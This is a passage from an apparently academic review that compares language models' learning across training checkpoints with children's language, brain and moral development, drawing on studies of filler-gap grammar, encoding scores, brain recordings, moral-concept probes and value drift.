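The model therefore uses partly shared information for the two constructions, though less of the effect carries over than we would expect from a single general mechanism. The direction also worked better when both sets of sentences were about living things, or both about objects. Rare topicalization helped with common questions more than the reverse, which is the opposite of what Desai and Nair had expected, but the difference disappeared with further training.

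Children are sensitive to filler-gap sentences by about 18 months, long before they have heard 50 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that learners need some built-in bias towards the right kind of grammar. The model's late sensitivity is evidence that it differs from children, but not that a missing bias is the reason. The model also learned without sights, sounds or conversation, and its early scores may have been low because it could barely tell the sentences apart. The result also comes from a single released model, so other training runs might differ.

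Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that directions learned with this search method often failed on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template. Desai and Nair tested new sentences, but built both constructions from the same 50 nouns and 30 verbs, so some of the apparent sharing could depend on those words.

Kumon and Yanaka got consistent results with plain activation patching, which doesn't require learning a direction. In Pythia with 1 billion parameters, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 were important in all seven filler-gap constructions they tested. They also compared six checkpoints and found that the effects for embedded questions, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", were close to their final size by step 4,000. For a construction about 15 times rarer, the effects were still below their final size at step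 10,000. The model came to use the same heads for both constructions, but sooner for the more frequent one.

Strengthening those three heads made the model more accurate on most of the BLiMP filler-gap tests it hadn't already mastered. It also helped with other grammar, including agreement across an intervening noun. The heads may therefore track relations between distant words in general. This matters for comparisons with children, because a part that researchers find using one construction may also serve others.

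### Whether one form blocks another

In the dual-route account, finding "went" in memory stops a speaker from saying "goed". Statistical preemption is a related idea about whole sentences, in which repeatedly hearing one form teaches a learner to avoid an alternative with the same meaning. People hear "She donated the books to the library" and come to reject "She donated the library the books". The rival idea, entrenchment, is that hearing "donate" often, in any kind of sentence, makes people reluctant to use it in new ways.

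*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared the two ideas in 14 models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the extra surprisal of the unusual form correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences across 80 verbs. The researchers then matched 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative with 20 equally common verbs that don't. The unusual form added 2.36 bits of surprisal per word for the first group and 0.91 for the second, which favours preemption.

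To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues further trained a small GPT-2 model on sentences in which they had changed how often different forms appeared. Tripling the frequency of the usual form for ten verbs raised the extra surprisal of the unusual form by 0.73 bits. Making both forms equally common lowered it by 0.43 bits, and tripling the frequency of the unusual form lowered it by 0.29 bits. The extra surprisal hardly changed for verbs with balanced sentences.

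Guo and colleagues take the larger effect of the usual form as support for preemption, but concede that the model's original training already favoured that form. It is also puzzling that tripling the unusual form had the smallest effect, because it should weaken preemption more than equalising the two forms does. If a verb takes the usual form 60 per cent of the time, equalising lowers that share to half, while tripling the unusual form lowers it to a third.

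The experiment shows that changing the data changes the model's preferences. It doesn't show what happens inside the model, which Guo and colleagues say they did not test. It also doesn't show how a model first acquires a preference, because they started with a trained model. They ran this experiment only on sentences like those with "donate". Wang and colleagues, who trained models from scratch, found only mixed support for preemption.

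To test for blocking, researchers could suppress the parts of the network that promote "went" and measure how the probability of "goed" changes. Some increase is inevitable, because probabilities must add up to one. If "went" falls from 0.6 to zero and the suppression has no other effect, every other word becomes 2.5 times as likely. If blocking occurs, the probability of "goed" should rise by a larger factor than that, and by a larger factor than the probability of another wrong form such as "goly".

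### What would count as the same mechanism

If a model follows the dual-route procedure, searching memory and adding "-ed" only when the search fails, it should have an internal state that records whether the search succeeded. Researchers can test for this state by patching. If they copy it from a run on an invented verb, for which the search fails, into a run on "go", the model should produce "goed". The model should also add "-ed" to irregular verbs that weren't used to locate the state. If the copied activation instead makes "go" behave more like the verb it came from, the model probably doesn't separate searching from adding "-ed".

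Researchers can't copy such a state into a child, but they can make recall harder, for example by choosing rare verbs or saying the plain verb first. If children share the model's procedure, they should make errors on the same verbs as a model with a weakened search, and the errors should mostly be like "goed" rather than "wented". Researchers would have to derive these predictions from the model before looking at the children's errors. A match would then be much stronger evidence of a shared procedure than similar learning curves, although a different procedure might still produce the same errors.

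Finding similar components in two models can't replace this test. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2, trained on English, with a model of the same design trained on Chinese. In sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", both models used nearly the same types of attention head to detect the repeated name and choose the other one. Their shared design and shared task of predicting text could explain the similarity. A child's brain has no attention heads, so it can't be compared with a model in this way.

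*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the components transformers use for a given task differ with the model's design and size. Two models can therefore perform the same operation with different components, and so could a model and a child. Brain recordings can help show whether a child represents similar information, but they can't show what the child would say if that information were missing.

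## Comparing model training with the developing brain

Researchers can record a child's brain activity during a story, give a model the same story, and compare the model's representations with the brain activity. They can then ask whether the model's representations change during training as a child's do with age. Most such comparisons use a measure called the encoding score.

### How an encoding score works

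Suppose a person reads a thousand sentences in a brain scanner, and a model processes the same sentences. The researcher then takes three steps:

1. Put the brain responses in a table *Y*, with a row for each sentence and a column for each recording site. Put the model's activations in a table *X*, with a row for each sentence and a column for each unit.
2. Using most of the sentences, find the weights *W* that minimise ‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖². The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.
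3. Use the weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences. The encoding score at each site is the correlation *R* between the predicted and recorded responses.

For example, suppose a single unit has activations of 1, 2 and 3 for three sentences, and an electrode records 2, 4 and 6. Without a penalty, the best weight is 2. With *λ* = 14, the weight shrinks to 28 / (14 + 14) = 1. The predictions are then too small, but they correlate with the recordings just as well, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

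Brain recordings are noisy, so even a good model gets a low score for predicting a person's brain responses. Some researchers therefore divide the score by a ceiling, which they estimate from how well other people's responses predict that person's. If the ceiling is 0.14, a raw score of 0.07 becomes 0.5.

A high score means that a weighted mix of the model's activations predicts the brain's responses, but the model and the brain may still do different things with the information. For example, Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on a circle. A Clock network and a Pizza network with the same spacing would predict each other's circles perfectly, even though they add in different ways.

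Freedom to choose the weights can also make the wrong model fit best. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* generated simulated human judgments from each of 20 vision models, then fitted all 20 to those judgments. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had produced the data.

The score also does not penalise a model for information that the brain lacks. A model that represents everything a four-year-old's brain does, and much more, can score as well on the child's recordings as a model that represents only what the child's brain does.

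### Recordings from inside children's brains

Most participants in brain-imaging studies of language are healthy young adults, according to *Linguistics and human brain*. Linnea Evanson, who led the 2023 study of grammar in GPT-2 and children, studied a wider age range with Bulteau and colleagues in *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (2025). They recorded brain activity in 46 patients aged 2 to 46 who had electrodes implanted in their brains because of severe epilepsy. The patients had 7,427 electrodes in total and listened to a French audiobook of *The Little Prince* for an average of 40 minutes.

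Evanson and colleagues first predicted brain activity from features that linguists use. Some described speech sounds, such as whether a consonant is nasal. Others described how common a word is and its part of speech, but not its meaning. In the superior temporal gyrus, a region on the side of the brain that processes speech, the encoding score was 0.053 at ages 2 to 5, 0.129 at ages 6 to 11 and 0.116 from age 12.

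The researchers also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the features from brain activity, which is called decoding. Decoding results for speech sounds did not differ reliably with age. Word-level features were harder to decode at ages 2 to 5 than in either older group, and in these youngest children the researchers could not detect them in the front of the temporal lobe, the lower parietal lobe or the lower frontal lobe.

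They then replaced the linguists' features with activations from the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1. They calculated encoding scores for the trained model and for a copy with random parameters, and took the difference as the gain from training. The gain was larger at ages 6 to 11 (*p* = 0.021) and from age 12 up (*p* = 0.041) than at ages 2 to 5. These are one-tailed tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both *p*-values, and the second would be above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

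Training raised Llama's encoding scores even in the youngest group, so Evanson and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model learned representations found only in older brains. Their results for Llama also did not differ reliably between ages 6 to 11 and 12 and over, which suggests a change around the start of school rather than anything specific to adults. The decoding results for wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on recorded speech, did not vary clearly with age.

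The smaller gain in young children could also come from noisier recordings or less attention to the story. If noise halved every correlation, it would halve the gain from training too. The results for speech sounds make a general loss of signal less likely, but a non-significant difference in a sample this small cannot rule it out. The Llama result may also partly reflect the same effect as the word-level result. A trained language model has learned which words are common and which are nouns, so it should better predict activity in brains where those features are easier to detect.

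### Why two points are not a trajectory

The study compared an untrained model with a fully trained one and used no checkpoints in between, so it can't show that Llama passed through a stage resembling a young child's brain. The invented scores below show what intermediate checkpoints could add.

| | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older listeners | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
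| Young children, same representations but noisier recordings | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Young children, representations like the halfway model's | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Both groups of young children show a smaller gain than older listeners, as in the real study. Only the scores halfway through training distinguish the two groups. If the children's recordings are noisier, their scores keep rising in proportion to the older listeners' scores. If the children instead represent only what the model has learned by halfway, their scores level off at that point. Their scores needn't fall afterwards, because the encoding score doesn't penalise the extra information in the trained model.

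No one seems to have published this test. Evanson and colleagues offer their recordings on request, and the necessary training checkpoints exist for Pythia and Olmo 3. However, the recordings are of people listening to a French audiobook, so the model must have been trained on enough French.

The comparison would still be between different people of different ages, with electrodes placed where their doctors needed them. It would also miss the first two years of life, because surgeons rarely implant such electrodes that early.

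### A vision model followed through training

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) compared a vision model at many training checkpoints with recordings of brain activity, but only in adults. The model was the largest version of DINOv3, a family of models that learn from unlabeled images, and has 7 billion parameters. Eight people were recorded with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen and shows where activity occurs, and four with MEG, which picks up magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs.

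They used three measures of similarity and calculated a half time for each, meaning how far into training it reached half its final value.

| Measure | What it compares | Half time |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal score | Whether deeper layers of the model match later brain responses | 0.7% of training |
| Encoding score | How well the model's activations predict brain activity | 2% |
| Spatial score | Whether deeper layers match areas further from the primary visual cortex | 4% |

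The average encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09, and the best recording site reached 0.45, which corresponds to about 20 per cent of the variation at that site. Even 2 per cent of training amounts to about 800 million images, which would take a person about 25 years to see at one image per second without sleep.

The model came to match the visual areas at the back of the brain early in training and the prefrontal areas late. Half times were longer in areas farther from the primary visual cortex (*R* = 0.91) and in areas that grow more between infancy and adulthood (*R* = 0.88). They were also longer in areas that are thicker, respond more slowly and have less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals.

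Raugel and colleagues suggest that the model's training may reproduce part of how the visual brain develops. Their closest evidence to data on children is the link to cortical growth, but this concerns the cortex's surface area, not what it represents. A region could grow a lot after its representations have settled. The four cortical properties also tend to be correlated, since the areas that mature slowly are thicker, slower and less myelinated, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

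A more general explanation is that simple visual features, such as edges, are easier to learn than the complex ones that depend on them. Any layered network that learned in this order would first match the brain areas that represent simple features, whether or not children's brains develop in the same way. Raugel and colleagues accept that DINOv3 is hierarchical by design and that other designs might behave differently.

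### Satellite photographs and cells

Raugel and colleagues tested how much of the match depends on human-like input by training three copies of a smaller DINOv3 model on 10 million images each. One received ordinary photographs from the web, another satellite photographs, and the third microscope images of cells. Training improved all three measures for all three models, but the model trained on ordinary photographs ended with the highest scores. Its advantage appeared in both the primary visual cortex and a prefrontal area.

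People don't grow up looking at cells through a microscope, so the improvement in the other two models must come from structure that many kinds of images share and from the design of the network. A model can therefore resemble the brain to some degree without anything like human visual experience.

The advantage of ordinary photographs is harder to interpret. The people in the scanner were looking at photographs of everyday scenes and objects, so the model trained on ordinary photographs was the only one of the three tested on a familiar kind of picture. Its higher scores might reflect that familiarity rather than a more human way of seeing. Web photographs are also a poor substitute for a child's view, since adults took most of them and chose what to show. Training on video from cameras worn by children, like those that supplied the transcripts for Feng and colleagues, would be a closer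 test.

Experiments like this are still the right kind. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that similar learning curves are only a correlation until researchers change the training data, its order or the model's design, and check whether the trajectory changes as a theory predicts. Here, the useful test is whether the satellite and cell models also match visual areas before prefrontal ones. If they do, human-like input can't be what produces that order.

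### Grammar and the language network

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) did the same for language, using 34 checkpoints from each of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared the models with five sets of brain recordings, focusing on the language network, a group of mostly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

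The scores stayed close to those of the untrained models for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off. The 128 million figure is weak evidence of how much language a brain-like learner needs, because Pythia has had only about 60 parameter updates by that point.

During training, brain similarity followed the models' scores on grammar tests, including BLiMP, more closely than their scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning. Grammar scores levelled off early, as brain similarity did, while knowledge and reasoning scores kept improving. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that learning grammar drives the rise in brain similarity. However, any ability that improves quickly and then levels off would follow the same curve. Brain similarity also began to rise before the grammar scores did, which is some evidence against their conclusion. The researchers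 suggest that tests scored as right or wrong may miss gradual early progress.

Up to about 2 billion tokens of training, the models' brain similarity rose as they got better at predicting the next word and as their surprisal became more like people's reading times. After that, both relationships faded, and in the larger models brain similarity and similarity to reading times moved in opposite directions. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming better than people at predicting text. A finished model may therefore be a worse choice for comparison with people than an earlier checkpoint.

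Other studies disagree about whether better models are more brain-like. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, tested 28 finished models and found that the encoding score rose steadily with the logarithm of model size (*R* = 0.95). AlKhamissi and colleagues found no such benefit when they took the same number of units from every model, which removes the advantage larger models get from having more units to weight. The two studies also looked at different parts of the brain. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier included reliable sites anywhere, and size mattered most in areas such as the precuneus, which lies outside the usual language network.

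The timing varies between studies as well. *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network* (Duan, Wang and Cai, 2026) tracked one Pythia model across 31 checkpoints and found that its brain scores kept rising until nearly 100 billion tokens. The model made half of its improvement in next-word prediction by about 512 million tokens, but its brain scores didn't reach their halfway point until about 4 billion.

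### Does the order match children's?

These studies allow a rough check of whether models come to match brain areas in the same order that those areas develop word-level representations in children. The orders agree for frontal areas. Duan and colleagues found that the model matched these areas late. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also describes a delayed match there across 19 checkpoints. Evanson and colleagues could not detect word-level features in the lower frontal lobe of their youngest group.

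The front of the temporal lobe is an exception, because the studies' results conflict there. It was among the first areas that Duan and colleagues could predict from the model, and Liu and colleagues also found an early match there, but Evanson and colleagues detected no word-level features in it at ages 2 to 5. The same conflict appears in the angular gyrus, part of the lower parietal lobe, which Duan and colleagues' model also matched early.

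This comparison is loose because the children's results come from electrodes and simple word features, while the model results come from adult fMRI scans. In the children's results, an area can also seem to lack a representation because it has too few electrodes. Still, a general move from the back of the brain to the front doesn't fully describe either sequence. Duan and colleagues say their results don't imply that language model training resembles human language development.

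Encoding scores also mix what a model has just learned with what it learned earlier. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) separates the two by comparing brain recordings with the changes between a model's checkpoints. In a model trained by prediction, the changes resembled activity in sensory and movement areas early in training and in language areas later. The brain recordings stayed fixed, so this trajectory too shows change only in the model.

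### What else can produce the scores

A model can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with language. An influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. The most detailed criticism is *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the three sets of recordings used in that study.

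Part of the problem was how researchers chose the test sentences. Brain signals drift slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other regardless of their content. If sentences 3 and 5 of a passage are in the training set and sentence 4 is in the test set, a model can predict the response to sentence 4 just by representing it as similar to its neighbours. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that encoded only which sentences were close together. It did at least as well as GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

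When the researchers held out whole passages or stories instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero. The link between next-word prediction and brain similarity disappeared among models that take context into account.

Simpler features still explained most of what was left. They included the position of a word or sentence in the text, the rate at which words arrived, and, for one set of recordings, GloVe vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect each word's usual meaning.

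| Recordings | People | Simple features used | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variation they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading short passages, fMRI | 10 | Position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% |
| Reading single sentences, electrodes | 5 | Position and word rate | Over 80% |
| Listening to stories, fMRI | 5 | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate accounted for over 98 per cent in every set. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics and still found that their untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones on the passage recordings. They took this as a sign that the network's design is already somewhat brain-like, and found that information about word position contributed to the result. The two groups' findings are compatible, but sharing information about sentence position with a brain is much less interesting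 than sharing a way of processing language.

All three sets of recordings are among the five that AlKhamissi and colleagues used. Position and word rate are the same at every checkpoint, so they can't easily explain why the scores rise during training. Word meanings could explain the rise, because a model learns them from text. To test whether grammar matters, the researchers would need to add fixed word meanings to the regression at every checkpoint and see how much of the rise remains.

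*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to suspect that word meanings explain the match between models and brains. The researchers analysed fMRI scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Models that take context into account predicted brain activity in all three languages, but they did not consistently outperform fixed word representations.

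*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) went further and found that controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time, explained every apparent match in three sets of recordings. An artificial signal passed all the tests, so they could detect similarity when it was there. But the model's raw score, before any controls, was above zero in only 35 of 414 comparisons. Models in most other studies predict brain activity at least weakly, so Jia's result may reflect these particular features and recordings more than language models in general.

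### Replies to the criticism

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper in *Open reviews* (2025). He agrees that mixing neighbouring sentences between training and test sets is a mistake, but warns against dismissing the whole field over it. Many research groups had always held out continuous stretches of a recording for testing. The three sets of recordings are small and mostly use short, artificial texts, while studies with longer stories and more people have found the link between next-word prediction and brain similarity.

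Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published paper. They limit their conclusions to the three sets, and of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had mixed neighbouring moments in this way. They also concede that a feature that tracks position may be picking up part of language processing, because in the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the person builds up the meaning.

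Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, addresses a different worry, that a model with thousands of units could match almost anything. The similarity between models and fMRI responses remained after he reduced the number of dimensions, and it was specific to models trained on human language. This makes a purely mathematical accident unlikely. But models trained on human language also learn word frequencies and word meanings, which could also explain the similarity, so the result can't show that models and brains share a method.

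The study of children avoids some of these problems. Evanson and colleagues tested their encoding models on continuous stretches of the audiobook, and subtracting the untrained model's score should remove much of the effect of position and word rate. This subtraction doesn't remove the effect of word frequency or fixed word meanings, which only the trained model has learned. Controlling for both in the regression would show whether older children's brains share more with Llama than knowledge of individual words.

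A stronger study would combine that control with intermediate checkpoints and a change to the training data. For example, researchers could train one model on normal sentences and another on the same sentences with the words shuffled within each. Both would learn which words are common and which tend to occur together, but only the first could learn much grammar. If grammar is what older children's brains share with a trained model, the first model should better predict recordings of their brain activity, and its advantage should be smaller in the youngest children even after allowing for their noisier recordings.

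## Tracking moral concepts and values through training

Children's moral judgments may also follow a U-shaped curve. Infants and older children seem to judge people by their intentions, while preschoolers often judge them by the outcomes of their actions. A researcher could look for the same curve across a model's checkpoints, but psychologists disagree about what the curve means in children, and some of the evidence for it is weak.

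### From outcomes to intentions

The psychologist Jean Piaget told children about a well-meaning child who accidentally breaks 15 cups and an ill-intentioned child who accidentally breaks one. Six- and seven-year-olds thought the first child was naughtier, while older children blamed the second (Margoni and Surian, 2016, *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*). *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* puts Piaget's turning point at about age eight.

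When the tasks are simpler, children judge by intention at a younger age. Even three-year-olds can take intentions into account, and children older than four or five rely on them more than on outcomes. The shift is clearest when intention and outcome conflict. As children grow up, they condemn accidental harm less and failed attempts to harm more.

Research on infants added the early part of the U-shaped curve. In one puppet show, eight-month-olds preferred a puppet that tried to help over one that hindered, whether or not the help succeeded. They showed no preference between a successful helper and a failed one, which suggests they responded to the intention.

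Margoni and Surian describe two explanations for the dip, and favour the second. Preschoolers may lack the adult concept of wrongdoing and have to build it, or they may have it but not yet be able to hold back the obvious answer about the broken cups when an adult questions them. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* (Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin, 2018) supports the second explanation with two experiments on 195 three- and four-year-olds, who watched a puppet show designed for infants. The children called puppets with better intentions nicer and chose to punish those with worse intentions, whatever the outcome.

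The infants reached for puppets, while the preschoolers answered questions about stories, so the difference in tests may explain the dip. The infant results are also in doubt. In 2024, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues at 37 laboratories repeated an earlier and simpler experiment, and infants chose the helper only about half the time.

### Moral rules and conventions

Children also learn to distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventional ones, such as raising a hand before speaking. The psychologist Elliot Turiel drew this distinction, and researchers usually test for it by asking children whether an act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Judith Smetana reported in 1981 that children aged about two and a half to five already treated hitting as wrong even without a rule against it.

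Later work questioned how clear the distinction is. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that many adults accepted the whipping of a sailor if it happened centuries ago, when captains were allowed to do it. If adults let authority and custom excuse some harms, a model that does the same may still resemble people.

Moral Foundations Theory offers a longer list to compare. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity), and some versions add liberty. Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, collected the earliest signs of each from other studies:

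| Concern | Early sign in children | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Preferring helpers to hinderers | 5–6 months |
| Fairness | Expecting equal shares | 9–15 months |
| Authority | Anticipating what their mother forbids | 16 months |
| Loyalty | Treating harm within a group as a breach of obligation | 3 years |

They gave no age for purity because the evidence was too thin. They also caution that the timeline is approximate, since a baby's gaze and a four-year-old's explanation are very different measures.

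Ramezani and colleagues then searched 384,695 utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six for words used in a moral sense. Words for care and fairness tended to appear earlier and more often than words for authority, loyalty and purity, and care words were by far the most common. If a model learned care words first, word frequency might therefore be the reason.

### Representing, stating and acting

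The dispute over preschoolers depends on the difference between representing a moral concept and stating a judgment. A four-year-old may recognize that a child broke some cups by accident and still say the child was naughty. Acting on a concept can come even later. Margoni and Surian note that infants seem to expect fairness years before children consistently behave fairly.

The same distinction applies to models. A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about harm, which is the minimum needed to say that the model represents harm. A questionnaire shows what the model states about harm. To find out whether the model acts on a value, a researcher has to give it a task in which the value affects its behavior, preferably one where following the value means giving something up.

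### Moral words before moral context

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model represents at 37 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart over the first 36,000 training steps. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell apart the two sentences of a minimal pair. As a baseline, Reblitz-Richardson used a classifier given only the words in each sentence.

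| Difference between the sentences | Example | Step at which probes reach 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Words-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| A positive or negative word | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | Lying to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
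| Grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The sets come in the same order in the last column as in the third, so the probes succeeded earliest where the words alone revealed the most about the correct label. A probe can separate "betrayed" from "greeted" once the model has begun to group words by the contexts they appear in. The early onset therefore doesn't show that the model learns morality before grammar. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that it measures how quickly moral vocabulary becomes separable and isn't evidence of moral reasoning.

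The order of the last two sets is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson split the context-dependent sentences for training and testing in four ways, and the probes reached 70 per cent at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The grammar result, step 6,000, is within that range and comes from a single split. All the results come from one training run, so another run might give a different order.

A harder test gives better evidence that the model represents more than particular words. The context-dependent sentences fall into four groups, based on whether the moral meaning changes with the motive, the target, the consequence or someone's role. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three groups and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no key words with the others. In the finished model, the probe was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a words-only classifier.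 Across the checkpoints, its accuracy rose from 55 per cent before training to 67 per cent at step 2,000 and 78 per cent at step 5,000, then levelled off at about 82 per cent from step 9,000.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model takes moral meaning from context, but a simpler possibility is that the probe separates pleasant words ("protect", "safe", "innocent") from unpleasant ones ("humiliate", "hurt", "guilty"). A words-only classifier has no information about a word absent from its training data, but a language model may already group unpleasant words together. The probe's accuracy on new groups was clearly above its starting level by step 2,000, when the sentiment probe also passed its threshold. A useful control would be pairs in which the pleasant word makes the act worse, such as "She smiled as the dog drowned" and "She wept as the dog drowned".

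By step 1,000, the model had been trained on about 2 billion tokens, far more language than a child hears. Any stage of training comparable to early childhood would therefore have come before the first trained checkpoint.

### Changes that accuracy misses

The probe for morally loaded words reached about 95 per cent accuracy by step 4,000 and then barely changed. To look for later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring the probe's accuracy below 60 per cent, with a smaller amount suggesting a more fragile representation. The amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of this apparent decline was due to the scale of the activations, since the same noise does more damage to small activations than to large ones. After a correction for scale, the figures were 13.8 and 15.0.

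The noise test did show a difference between kinds of moral text. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and trained one copy on fables and fairy tales, another on bare statements like "Stealing is wrong", and a third on Darwin. The probes were almost equally accurate, at 74 to 75 per cent. The copy trained on bare statements tolerated the least noise, and still did, narrowly, after correcting for scale. This hints that repeating moral rules teaches a model less robust distinctions than stories do, but the result comes from only one short training run of each kind.

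### Six related categories

Reblitz-Richardson's sequel from August 2026, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examines whether the model distinguishes kinds of moral concern. It uses a separate probe for each of care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so the probes can be compared by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

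In the finished model, the average similarity between the moral categories was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts, including tense and topic. The moral categories are therefore distinct but have something in common. This might be morality or emotional charge, because sentences about betrayal and cruelty are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson identified a control that would separate the two, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences, but did not run it.

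The similarity was 0.06 before training, 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to first learn what moral topics share and then slowly separate them. The evidence for the separation is weaker because the fall is much smaller than the rise.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that six moral categories form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. The model's directions showed no sign of this grouping, which ranked no higher than fourth at any layer among the ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three. But the test had little chance of detecting it, because with only ten possible splits, the *p*-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted grouping had fitted best.

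The probes can't test Ramezani and colleagues' order either. At step 1,000, the authority probe was right on all 16 of its test sentences and the care probe on 14. This is the reverse of the children's order, but a difference of two sentences is too small to rely on. By step 3,000, all six probes had reached 100 per cent.

### Moral and conventional violations in models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven models before and after post-training. Following Turiel's distinction between morality and social convention, they compared moral scenarios with violations of social norms. For each moral category, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for norm violations from the average for moral scenarios. They then measured how far labelled Reddit posts lay along that direction.

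All seven pretrained models separated every category from the norm violations, so post-training can't be the source of the distinction. But the separation was modest. In a typical pretrained model, a post about authority scored higher than a norm violation 61 per cent of the time, and a post about loyalty 56 per cent, where chance is 50. These figures come from whichever layer separated the two best, which inflates them. A model can also separate descriptions of hitting from descriptions of bad manners without treating hitting as still wrong when a teacher allows it.

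Yu and colleagues also found that adding a category's direction to a model's activations raised the model's score for that category on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The effect grew steadily with the size of the change in 68 of 70 combinations of model and category. This is evidence that the directions influence what the models state, but it doesn't show that they influence behavior.

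The predicted grouping didn't appear here either. In 12 of the 14 versions, sanctity stood apart from the rest and fairness lay closer to authority than to care. Reblitz-Richardson most often found sanctity paired with care, so the two studies suggest different alternatives. Yu and colleagues add that the grouping varies between human cultures, so its absence is weak evidence that a model is unlike people.

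Post-training made the care category more distinct in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but made all five categories less distinct in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The study measured the models only before and after post-training, so it can't show when these changes happened.

### When models acquire their stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the views that models expressed over the course of post-training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each question at every checkpoint. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. *Value Drifts* defines a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities, so its "values" are patterns in what a model says.

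Training on example answers changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. WildChat consists of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and 72.3 per cent of its relevant answers were neutral. After training on it, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and nearly all of that change happened in the first 9 per cent of the training. Alpaca consists of machine-written instructions and answers, and 67 per cent of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca made it 15 points more likely to be supportive but hardly more likely to be neutral. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

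The models then went through preference training, on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues report that two popular datasets left the models' stances largely unchanged. Their figures show some sizeable exceptions, including a 27-point rise in support on climate change with one method, but most shifts were much smaller.

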